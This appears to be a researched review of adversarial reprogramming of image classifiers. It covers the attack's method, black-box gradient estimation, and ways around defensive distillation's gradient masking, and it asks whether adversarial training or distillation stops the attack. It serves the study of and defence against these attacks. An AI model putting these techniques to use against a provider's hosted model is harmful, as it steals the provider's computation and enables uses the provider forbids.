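# Do adversarial training and defensive distillation protect against adversarial reprogramming, and at what compute cost?

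## What is adversarial reprogramming, and what were the two defences built to stop?

Adversarial reprogramming is an attack that makes a trained machine-learning model perform a task its owner never intended, by changing only the inputs. The attacker learns one pattern, called the adversarial program, adds it to every input, and maps the model's outputs to answers for the new task. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. For example, a network trained to sort photographs of animals and objects can be made to classify handwritten digits. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein first demonstrated the attack, using image classifiers, in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018).

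By then researchers already had two well-known defences for such classifiers, adversarial training and defensive distillation. They built both to stop an older attack, the adversarial example, so the defences may not stop reprogramming. How much they might help depends on how the two attacks differ.

### From a wrong answer to a new task

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer for it. The usual recipe relies on the input gradient: the direction and rate at which the model's loss, its numerical measure of error, changes as the input changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, boiled the recipe down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

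η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the loss, and η the change added to the image. Every pixel moves up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an ε of 0.007, too small to see, changed a network's answer for a photograph.

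Someone who reprograms a model wants it to answer a different question correctly for images they have not yet seen, so one pattern has to work for all of them. An adversarial example only has to produce a wrong answer for one image, and the attacker normally calculates a new one for each image. In reprogramming, the attacker also doesn't work out the right answer for a new image in advance, because getting that answer is the reason for using the model. Researchers already knew that a single pattern could make a model misclassify many images. Elsayed and colleagues cite a patch that can switch a classifier's answer to "toaster" when it is in view. That patch pushes every image towards the same answer, whereas an adversarial program has to leave the model giving different, mostly correct answers to different inputs.

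In reprogramming, the change to the picture doesn't have to be small either. An adversarial example is meant to pass as an ordinary picture, but a reprogrammer sends their own pictures to somebody else's model, and in the simplest case no person looks at them.

### How the attack works

The attacker begins with a new task whose images are smaller than the ones the target model accepts. They place each small image x̃ in the middle of a blank canvas of the full size, which gives X̃. Around it goes the program:

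P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel of the full-size image. M is a mask with 0 where the small image sits and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying the two arrays entry by entry, so the program leaves the centre untouched. The tanh function squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as the rescaled ImageNet pixels. The mask is a convenience. Elsayed and colleagues used it to make the pictures easier to interpret, and the attack works without it. What the model receives is the sum:

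X_adv = X̃ + P

Next comes the label mapping, the rule that translates the model's original output classes into the classes of the new task. In the 2018 experiments this was an arbitrary table that the attackers wrote down beforehand and never adjusted. Only W remains to be learned, and the attacker chooses it to minimise

−log Pr(h(y_adv) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

where y_adv is the correct label in the new task, h(y_adv) is the ImageNet class (or classes) standing for it, and Pr is the probability that the model assigns to that class. The first term shrinks as the model puts more probability on the right stand-in. The second penalises large values in W, with a strength set by λ, so that the program does not merely fit its training images. The optimisation resembles ordinary neural-network training, with gradients flowing back through the whole network, except that they update the picture frame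 and leave the network as it was.

In the square-counting task, Elsayed and colleagues generated images of 36 by 36 pixels containing between one and ten white squares, each in one of sixteen possible positions. They put each image in the centre of a 299-by-299 picture, so the program filled nearly 99% of the area. The first ten ImageNet classes stood for the ten counts, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. A person would see a small grid of squares in a wide, strange-looking border. The model would return the name of an animal, which the attacker would convert back to a count.

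In the published settings, learning the program takes 60,000 to 300,000 update steps on four to eight graphics processors, depending on the task and the network. After that, the attacker needs very little computation, just one addition to build each input and one look-up to decode the answer. The model's owner pays to run the network between those two steps.

### Results on undefended models

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six networks with ordinary ImageNet training to perform three new tasks: counting squares, classifying MNIST digits, and classifying CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives reprogramming accuracy, the share of new-task test inputs that the reprogrammed model classifies correctly.

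| Network | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% |

The reprogrammed networks were close to perfect at counting and at classifying MNIST digits. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy was mediocre, near what a plain fully connected network typically reaches. Random guessing would score about 10% on MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST is so easy that a defence might weaken the attack considerably before the MNIST score dropped, so a high MNIST score on a defended model is weaker evidence that the defence failed than it seems.

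The attack does not seem to depend on similarity between the old task and the new one. When Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digits so that they no longer resembled a picture, accuracy on the six networks stayed between 96.8% and 97.2%. A failure reported in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* also suggests this. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to make a small network that classified handwritten Chinese digits classify Arabic ones, which they had expected to be easier than starting from an ImageNet network, but the attack failed however they tuned it. That network had no defence, so a failed attack on a defended model is weak evidence that the defence works unless the same attack succeeds on the same model without the defence.

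Untrained networks with random weights did poorly in 2018, when five of the six scored under 46% on MNIST. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) got much better results from untrained networks by initialising their normalisation layers suitably. The earlier failures may have been due more to badly scaled numbers inside the networks than to a lack of learned features.

The program can also be made smaller or hidden. Elsayed and colleagues limited its area, then reduced its strength until it was almost invisible, and finally hid both the program and the scrambled digit inside an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The attack still worked each time, but with lower accuracy. So an attacker with no reason to hide the program would choose a large, garish frame, but a filter for odd-looking pictures would not rule out reprogramming.

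The 2018 figures also understate what is possible now, largely because those attackers used a crude label mapping. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compares several mappings on ResNet-18, a small ImageNet network. With a random mapping and an input pattern trained for 200 passes, CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.0%, much as in 2018. The paper's own method doesn't train a pattern. It runs the new task's training images through the model once, records all 1,000 output scores for each image, and fits a statistical rule that uses those scores to separate the new classes. This raises accuracy to 86.2%, or to 95.3% with a larger network trained on far more images.

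Strictly speaking, this is only half of reprogramming, since the attacker reinterprets the outputs and learns no program. A defence that only made the input pattern hard to learn would still not stop it, provided the model returns its full list of scores. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues were looking for an efficient way to adapt models and made their comparison on standard models, not defended ones.

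### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose part of a model computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by εmn. Each change can be too small to see, but with tens of thousands of pixels the shift in the sum is large. Even a purely linear classifier is therefore vulnerable.

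Reprogramming is different here, and Elsayed and colleagues show it in a few lines. Take a linear model whose input consists of the attacker's data x̃ and the program p, side by side. Its output is

v₁ · x̃ + v₂ · p

where v₁ and v₂ are the fixed weights for the two parts. The program appears only in the second term, and that term is the same number for every image. It can push all the outputs up or down together, so that the model favours one class throughout. It cannot alter v₁, which determines how the model treats the data. If a linear model scores pictures by brightness, a program can raise every score by ten points, but the pictures will stay in order of brightness and the model will not start counting squares. A program that changes the task needs a model in which program and data interact.

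Englert and Lazić show what such an interaction can look like in networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, units that output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Adding a program to the input adds a constant to each neuron's sum. For a given new task, some neurons push the output the right way and others push it the wrong way. The program they construct adds nothing to the sums of the helpful neurons and a large negative constant to those of the unhelpful ones, which drives the unhelpful neurons' outputs towards zero. The network's weights stay the same, but its output now comes mostly from the helpful neurons.

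They prove that, for networks with random weights and no more neurons than input dimensions, such programs can come arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy on a simple two-class task as the input grows. They also prove that training on a certain kind of idealised data can make reprogramming fail, with accuracy falling towards 50%, the level of chance. Training can therefore remove the weakness in principle, but this proof covers two-layer networks and ordinary training without any defence.

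### Theft, misuse and use with permission

The most direct harm that Elsayed and colleagues named is stolen computation. For example, an attacker could reprogram a photo service's cloud-hosted image classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated sign-ups, and then open spam accounts at the service's expense. They thought a greater danger was that someone might use a provider's model for work that the provider's ethical rules forbid. They also mentioned AI assistants turned into spies or spam bots. These harms were hypothetical, and their experiments used networks with publicly available weights.

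Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* that stealing computation is pointless if the attacker could train an equally good model that takes less compute to run than the adversarial program alone. Their own program takes very little compute. It turns each word or symbol of a text into a small patch of pixels and tiles the patches into a picture. They used it to make image classifiers sort text by sentiment and topic, and DNA sequences by type. Hardly anyone needs to steal a digit classifier, which takes little compute to train and run. The economic threat grows with the value of the target model, but the threat of forbidden use does not depend on that value in the same way.

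Adversarial reprogramming also has a legitimate use, known as visual prompting. A model's owner or an authorised user learns one pattern that, when added to every image, lets a frozen model handle a new task. This is a form of transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another) that takes little compute. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) says that visual prompting and adversarial reprogramming serve the same purpose. Its method resizes the new images to fill the frame and lays the pattern over them, whereas the 2018 attack put the pattern around a small image as a border. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, the learned pattern raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.0% to 94.2%. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the two terms interchangeably, and the survey *Neural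 Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) attributes a model's adaptability to the same sensitivity to inputs that makes adversarial examples possible.

This overlap is useful because few experiments directly test defences against reprogramming, and applying visual prompting to a defended model measures much the same thing for a benign purpose. It also means that a provider who blocked reprogramming might take away a cheap way for customers to adapt the model.

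### What the attacker knows

Elsayed and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who knows all the model's weights and can compute exact gradients for the program. This assumption is realistic for any service that runs a publicly released model, because the attacker can download a copy and learn the program in private. The attacker then needs only an ordinary customer's access to run the program on the service.

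A black-box attacker can only send queries and read outputs. They can still learn a program by estimating the gradient, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, describe for an existing method called BAR:

∇ℓ(P) ≈ (d/q) · Σᵢ [(ℓ(P + μuᵢ) − ℓ(P)) / μ] · uᵢ

The attacker shifts the current program P by a small amount μ in a random direction uᵢ, queries the model again, and records the change in the loss ℓ. Averaging over q such directions gives a noisy estimate of the gradient for all d adjustable values, and the method needs a very large number of queries. Zhang and colleagues found that methods of this type brought little or no improvement on GPT-4o, a recent commercial model.

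In the other black-box method, the attacker first attacks a surrogate model they own and hopes the attack also works on the real target. A defence can look much better against this weaker attacker than against one who has the target's weights, so a claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies the attacker.

### The two defences

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss, so that it learns to resist such perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method, and the error rate of a network on the altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The usual formula now is the one that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a min-max problem:

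min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a training image x with label y, the inner part of the formula finds the change δ, from a set S of allowed changes, that raises the loss L the most. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to make the average of those worst-case losses as small as possible (E stands for the average over the data). S usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget, which is the largest change that the defence trains the model to resist.

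Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. They take a small step along the sign of the input gradient, pull the image back if it has left the budget, and repeat. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps and a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Training on these images produced a robust model, as opposed to a standard model trained without such perturbations. The robust model correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 45.8% under a twenty-step white-box attack, and 64.2% when the altered images came from a separately trained copy of the network.

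Any protection the formula offers is limited to changes inside S. The MNIST network had a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded that figure. An adversarial program can change a pixel from mid-grey to full black or white, which is about sixteen times the CIFAR-10 budget. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed the one adversarially trained network in their experiments almost as easily as the others.

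*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. This is meant to shrink the input gradients, so that a small change to an image changes the output less. Papernot and colleagues deliberately left aside inputs very far from the training data, reasoning that people, at least, can easily spot them.

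## Does adversarial training stop reprogramming?

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that their attack worked as well on an adversarially trained network as on a standard one. But they used an easy task and an early kind of adversarial training that gave little protection even against ordinary adversarial examples. In two papers from 2025, researchers tried visual prompting on more robust models, and accuracy on the new task often fell by half or more. Also training a small layer on top of the model's outputs recovered most of the lost accuracy.

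### The 2018 test

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an Inception V3 adversarially trained on ImageNet so that it classified MNIST digits. It got 97.52% of the test images right, compared with 97.53% for the standard Inception V3. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the two scores differ by one image. The gap was slightly wider on the training images, where the adversarially trained model got 97.61% and the standard one got 97.81%.

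The robust model took more training to reprogram. Based on the settings in the paper's appendix, the team used 30 million digit images to train the program for the robust model (100,000 steps with 50 images on each of six graphics processors), or 500 passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images. For the standard network, they used 24 million (60,000 steps with 100 images on each of four processors), or 400 passes. They also used 24 million for each of the other five standard networks.

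It is unclear whether the extra 25% of training compute is a sign of resistance. The team also used a weaker penalty on large program values (a λ of 0.01, down from 0.05) and a learning rate that fell more slowly, and the paper doesn't explain these changes. The robust model may have needed the extra training, or the usual settings might have worked too. The paper reports only final accuracies, so we can't compare how quickly the two programs improved. Either way, the added burden on an attacker is small, because the extra compute is needed only once and the resulting program works equally well.

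Elsayed and colleagues concluded from the result that standard defences do little against reprogramming, probably because the attack has a different goal, makes much larger changes to the input and uses unfamiliar data. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one network and one task, and they report no scores for robust models on counting squares, CIFAR-10 or the scrambled digits.

MNIST is also an easy task, since even a ResNet V2 50 with random weights reached 93.3% on it after reprogramming. CIFAR-10 would have been a more informative test, because the standard Inception V3 scored only 69.1% on it.

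### Which kind of adversarial training was it?

Elsayed and colleagues don't name the exact robust model they tested in 2018. They cite *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), which discusses several robust versions of Inception V3. Judging by ImageNet accuracy, they probably used the version from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016). Elsayed and colleagues list 77.6% for their model, and the 2016 paper reports the same figure. The newer versions that Tramèr and colleagues trained scored 76.4% and 75.8%.

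In each batch of 32 training images, Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 with versions they had altered in a single step:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for image x, so the step pushes the image towards that class. They drew ε at random for each image because a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. The values ranged from 0 to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and averaged about 6. Each altered image counted 0.3 times as much as an unaltered one, so the altered images carried less than a quarter of the total weight in the loss.

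Adversarial training helped a lot against the same one-step attack, but barely helped against an attack that took many small steps. With ε at 16, the robust network classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack, compared with 29.5% for the standard network. Under repeated steps towards the least likely class, with the same total budget, accuracy was 1.5% for the robust network and 0.7% for the standard one.

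Tramèr and colleagues worked out why. A network can do equally well in this kind of training by resisting one-step attacks or by making them miss. The loss of the 2016 model curves sharply close to each image, so the gradient there is a poor guide to where the loss is high. This effect is usually called gradient masking. When Tramèr and colleagues shifted each image by a small random step before computing the gradient, the 2016 model's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, while that of a standard Inception V3 rose from 69.6% to 80.0%.

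Gradient masking can make a failed attack hard to interpret, since the attacker may have followed misleading gradients. The reprogramming attack succeeded, so masking evidently didn't prevent it. But an attacker could already fool this model using ordinary adversarial examples with slightly more effort. Adversarial training had also barely changed the model's normal performance, with ImageNet accuracy 0.4 points below that of the standard Inception V3.

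More robust ImageNet models had only just become available. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on multi-step attacks in 2016 and found no benefit. Mądry and colleagues then made training on projected gradient descent attacks work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* was the first paper to scale it to ImageNet, in March 2018.

### Visual prompting on sturdier models

Evidence on robust models comes from research on transfer learning. *Exploring Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a visual prompt is learned on a robust model. It mainly examines whether the prompted model resists adversarial examples on its new task, and was not designed to test a defence against reprogramming. The paper therefore treats low accuracy on the new task as a problem to fix, although that low accuracy would protect a provider worried about reprogramming.

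They took robust versions of four networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (2023), traces the robust ResNets to a 2020 paper by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*

These ResNets do hold up against multi-step attacks. In *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran twenty-step attacks on a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 from the same source. They allowed changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, which matches the budget in the networks' adversarial training but is smaller than the 2016 model's 16. The robust networks still classified 26.1% and 35.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0% for the standard versions. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unattacked images,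 which was 48.4% for the robust ResNet-18 and 69.8% for the standard one.

Li and colleagues tested each network with two label mappings. The better one, iterative label mapping, revises the match between old and new classes after every round of training, based on the model's current predictions. The table shows reprogramming accuracy for ResNet-50 with this mapping but without the extra method they propose.

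| New task | Number of classes | Random guessing | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 2.3% | 53.94% | 17.64% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 1.0% | 38.87% | 11.51% |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 102 | 1.0% | 26.23% | 17.70% |

Switching to the robust network removed about two thirds of the accuracy on traffic signs, 70% of it on CIFAR-100 and a third on flowers. ResNet-18 showed similar losses. The largest drop was on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, whose accuracy on flowers fell from 77.5% to 14.3%. All these scores are well above chance, so the adversarial pattern still had some effect, but a traffic-sign classifier that is wrong more than 80% of the time is not worth stealing.

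The size of the gap is uncertain. The standard networks came from different software libraries than the robust ones, so the two groups may differ in more than adversarial training. Li and colleagues also report single values, with no measure of spread over repeated runs.

They suggest that a robust model is harder to reprogram because the boundaries between its classes are more complicated and a pattern can't move them. Patterns for standard models look like random noise, while those for robust models contain textures and recognisable shapes, including something like a bird.

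To recover accuracy, Li and colleagues made the label mapping more flexible. Their method merges the model's 1,000 outputs into small groups, keeps the highest score in each group, and matches the groups to the new classes. On the robust ResNet-50, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points to 19.46% on traffic signs, by 1.2 points to 12.70% on CIFAR-100, and by 4.8 points to 22.45% on flowers. Accuracy on flowers came within about four points of the standard network's, but the other two gaps hardly changed.

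Reprogramming worked better on some tasks. The robust ResNet-50 classified EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, with 58.1% accuracy, or 63.1% with the looser mapping. Random guessing would get 10%, so reprogramming can still work on a robustly trained network. Li and colleagues give no exact figures for standard networks on this task, so the loss from robust training is unknown.

They also adversarially trained the pattern while keeping the robust network frozen. This took about six times as long per pass through the data and used about 1.5 times the computing resources. On flowers, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under a one-step attack rose from 34.4% to 53.3%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On OxfordPets, a set of photographs of pet breeds, both figures fell.

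Whoever learns the pattern uses this compute, so it isn't part of the compute a provider would need for the defence. An attacker would need it only if they wanted the stolen classifier to resist adversarial examples better.

### What a trained output layer changes

Li and colleagues always matched each new class to an existing output or a group of outputs. Zhou and colleagues also tried a more flexible label mapping, a small trained layer that computes each new class's score from all 1,000 outputs. For a ten-class task, this layer has 10,010 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the network itself. An attacker can run it on their own computer if the service returns all 1,000 scores.

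Zhou and colleagues combined each mapping with different ways of adding the pattern, including a frame like the one from 2018 and a full-size overlay like that of Bahng and colleagues. The table shows reprogramming accuracy for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, with the standard network first and the robust network second.

| Pattern and label mapping | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
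| Frame, random mapping | 56.7% → 26.6% | 8.4% → 1.4% | 30.5% → 7.0% |
| Frame, iterative mapping | 58.7% → 32.5% | 20.4% → 9.0% | 37.7% → 10.3% |
| Frame, trained output layer | 71.6% → 56.7% | 46.8% → 34.2% | 58.8% → 29.0% |
| Overlay, random mapping | 61.8% → 41.1% | 12.2% → 4.4% | 66.4% → 25.1% |
| Overlay, iterative mapping | 69.2% → 58.0% | 36.9% → 31.8% | 70.4% → 35.5% |
| Overlay, trained output layer | 86.2% → 87.2% | 68.3% → 67.8% | 89.3% → 78.3% |

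With a frame and a one-to-one mapping, the robust network lost close to half its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more on the harder tasks. This agrees fairly well with Li and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-100 with iterative mapping, their robust ResNet-18 kept 46% of the standard network's accuracy, and the robust network in the frame design above kept 44%.

In the bottom row, the accuracy loss is gone on CIFAR-10 and nearly gone on CIFAR-100. On traffic signs it is still 11 points, but 78.3% accuracy would be good enough for some purposes. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result with XCiT-S12, a vision transformer. With the overlay and the trained layer, its robust version scored 92.0% on CIFAR-10, 74.1% on CIFAR-100 and 80.6% on traffic signs, between two and eight points below the standard version.

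The trained layer may account for most of the accuracy. With the overlay and the standard network, it reaches 86.2% on CIFAR-10, the same accuracy that *You Only Reprogram Once* got from a standard ResNet-18 without any learned pattern. The two papers used the outputs differently, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the pattern adds little once someone can train on the full list of scores.

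If so, the attacker is mostly reusing features the network has already learned, and the features of robust networks are well suited to reuse. Salman and colleagues found that robust ImageNet models often do better than standard ones in transfer learning, although they are less accurate on ImageNet itself.

A robust network is also a weaker classifier in general, which could explain some of the lost reprogramming accuracy. The results of Zhou and colleagues allow a rough check. The robust XCiT-S12 scores 70.6% on ImageNet, about the same as the standard ResNet-18. But with a frame and a random mapping, it reached only 35.7% on CIFAR-10 and 10.2% on traffic signs, against 56.7% and 30.5% for the ResNet. The architecture is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard XCiT-S12 was easier to reprogram than the standard ResNet-18 in this design. So the robust training itself seems to weaken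 the frame attack.

For the overlay with iterative mapping, however, the robust XCiT-S12 slightly beat the standard ResNet-18 on both CIFAR tasks and fell far behind only on traffic signs, with 41.8% against 70.4%. With this design, a general loss of accuracy could explain the drop on CIFAR.

Robust training can even make a network more attractive to attackers who want a reprogrammed classifier that is hard to fool. Zhou and colleagues measured how well reprogrammed classifiers resisted a twenty-step attack on the new task. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the overlay and the trained layer, accuracy under attack was 0.4% on the standard network and 35.2% on the robust one. When they adversarially trained the pattern and the layer as well, the robust network reached 54.2% under attack and 82.9% on unaltered images, compared with 24.2% and 44.1% for the standard network.

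### How both results can be true

The 2018 test found that reprogramming lost no accuracy on a robust model, while the 2025 papers found large losses. The design of the program doesn't explain the difference. Elsayed and colleagues used a frame and an arbitrary label table, which is closest to the top row of the table above, where robust training caused the largest proportional loss. If design were all that mattered, the 2018 attack should have lost much of its accuracy too.

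Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference. With a frame and a random mapping, the robust ResNet-18 kept 47% of the standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, 23% on traffic signs and 17% on CIFAR-100. MNIST is easier than all three.

The two cases also used different kinds of adversarial training. The 2016 method trained the network against one-step attacks and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point, while the robust ResNet-18 in the 2025 papers lost 21 points. If adversarial training makes a network harder to reprogram by changing what it learns, a method that barely changed the network would provide little protection.

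The papers don't show which of these two explanations matters more. Running CIFAR-10 on the 2016 model, or MNIST on one of the newer robust networks, would help separate them, but none of the three papers reports either test.

The studies also differed in training length. Elsayed and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 program for Inception V3 on 90 million images, or 1,800 passes through the training set, while Zhou and colleagues stopped after 60 passes. The extra training seems to have helped little on standard networks, since Zhou and colleagues reached 56.7% accuracy with ResNet-18 and a frame, and Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 networks reached between 58.6% and 69.1%. Robust networks may respond differently, so an attacker who trained for longer could perhaps recover some of the lost accuracy.

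The best available attack matters more to a provider than the average one, because attackers can choose which to use. If the service returns scores for all its classes, an attacker can use the trained layer (bottom row of the table), and robust training offers almost no protection against it on two of the three tasks. Returning only the top label would prevent this and push the attacker towards simpler mappings. On a robust ResNet-18, these mappings reached at most 58.0% on CIFAR-10 and 35.5% on traffic signs.

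That combination looks more promising than robust training alone, but this is an inference from transfer-learning results. The only attempt to get around a defence in either 2025 paper was the looser label mapping that Li and colleagues designed to recover accuracy. In all three papers, the person learning the program also had full access to the network's gradients, so the results don't show how well robust training would work against an attacker who can only send queries, or one who learns the program on a surrogate model.

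## Does defensive distillation stop reprogramming?

Defensive distillation probably doesn't stop reprogramming by an attacker who has the model's weights, but nobody seems to have tested this. It failed against the attacks it was meant to stop because it hid the gradients that attackers follow but left the model about as easy to fool as before. The loss that reprogramming minimises should get around the hidden gradients. An attacker who can only send queries might have more trouble.

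### How defensive distillation works

A classifier first gives every class a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. In the CIFAR-10 network that Papernot and colleagues used, the largest of the ten probabilities averaged 0.72 at a temperature of 1 and 0.11 at 40, where an even split would be 0.10.

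The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the training images through this network at the same temperature and record the probabilities, known as soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, still at the high temperature, with the soft labels as the correct answers.
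4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and deploy it.

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, so it adds a round of training but doesn't change the deployed model's speed.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to keep the second network from fitting its training images too tightly, because the labels show which classes look alike. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the image. They thought this lower sensitivity would remain in the weights after the temperature went back to 1, but said the idea needed more formal analysis.

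### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It ranks pixels by how much changing them would help get the image classified as a chosen wrong class, sets the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value, and stops after 112 changes if it hasn't succeeded. They ran the attack on 100 test images per dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every image, which made 900 attempts per network.

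Without distillation, the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts on MNIST and 87.89% on CIFAR-10. Distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced these rates to 0.45% and 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images never changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) later reported a similar result for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, with success falling from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

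Distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. On the CIFAR-10 network distilled at a temperature of 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 on the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. But an image classifier can't be that insensitive everywhere, because its output has to change completely somewhere between a picture of a cat and one of a truck.

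### Gradient masking

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained the tiny gradients. During training, softmax divides the logits by the temperature T, so the network learns to produce logits about T times larger. On MNIST, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

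The deployed network runs at a temperature of 1, so these logits are not scaled down. Softmax then gives almost all the probability to one class, and the other probabilities are so small that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds them to zero. Their gradients round to zero too, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.

This is another case of gradient masking. In the adversarially trained network from 2016, the gradients near an image were misleading, but in a distilled network they seem to vanish.

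An attacker with the weights can undo the masking by dividing the logits by T before applying softmax, which doesn't change the predicted class. With this change and two smaller ones, Carlini and Wagner got the pixel-changing attack to succeed in 96.4% of attempts on a distilled MNIST network, altering 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded in 86% of attempts on an undistilled network, although they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

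They went further in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), with attacks that skip softmax and work on the logits Z directly. To push an altered image x′ into class t, the attacker keeps the change small while also minimising

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

This is the amount by which the highest competing logit exceeds the logit of class t. κ sets how far the logit of class t must exceed all the others before the attack stops increasing the margin.

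Carlini and Wagner built three versions of their attack, each with a different measure of the size of a change, and all three succeeded every time on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They concluded that distillation had added almost no value. It did make the attacks slightly harder, because they had to change the images more. When the attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, distillation raised the average straight-line distance between the original and altered image from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But even a distance of 0.60 is a typical change of only about 3 per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale.

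### The 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could evade the original defence in two ways. Attackers could use an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's, which works because distillation only masks the gradients, or create adversarial examples on an undefended surrogate model and send them to the distilled one.

The revised defence drops the high temperature. The first network trains in the usual way, and then every training image goes through it about 20 times with a random selection of neurons switched off. The spread of the resulting logits, σ(x), measures how uncertain the network is about image x. The second network has an additional output class for outliers and trains on these labels:

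- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σ_max
- outlier class: α · σ(x)/σ_max

Here σ_max is the largest spread in the training set, and α, set to 0.9 in the main tests, sets the weight of the uncertainty. Papernot and McDaniel also added a term to the loss to handle very small perturbations.

They tested this version only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defence, and the network wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them as outliers. Against two of three white-box attacks, the network correctly classified or flagged a large share of moderately altered adversarial examples. The third attack still succeeded at some settings. Attacks through surrogate models did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that the new version relies less on masking.

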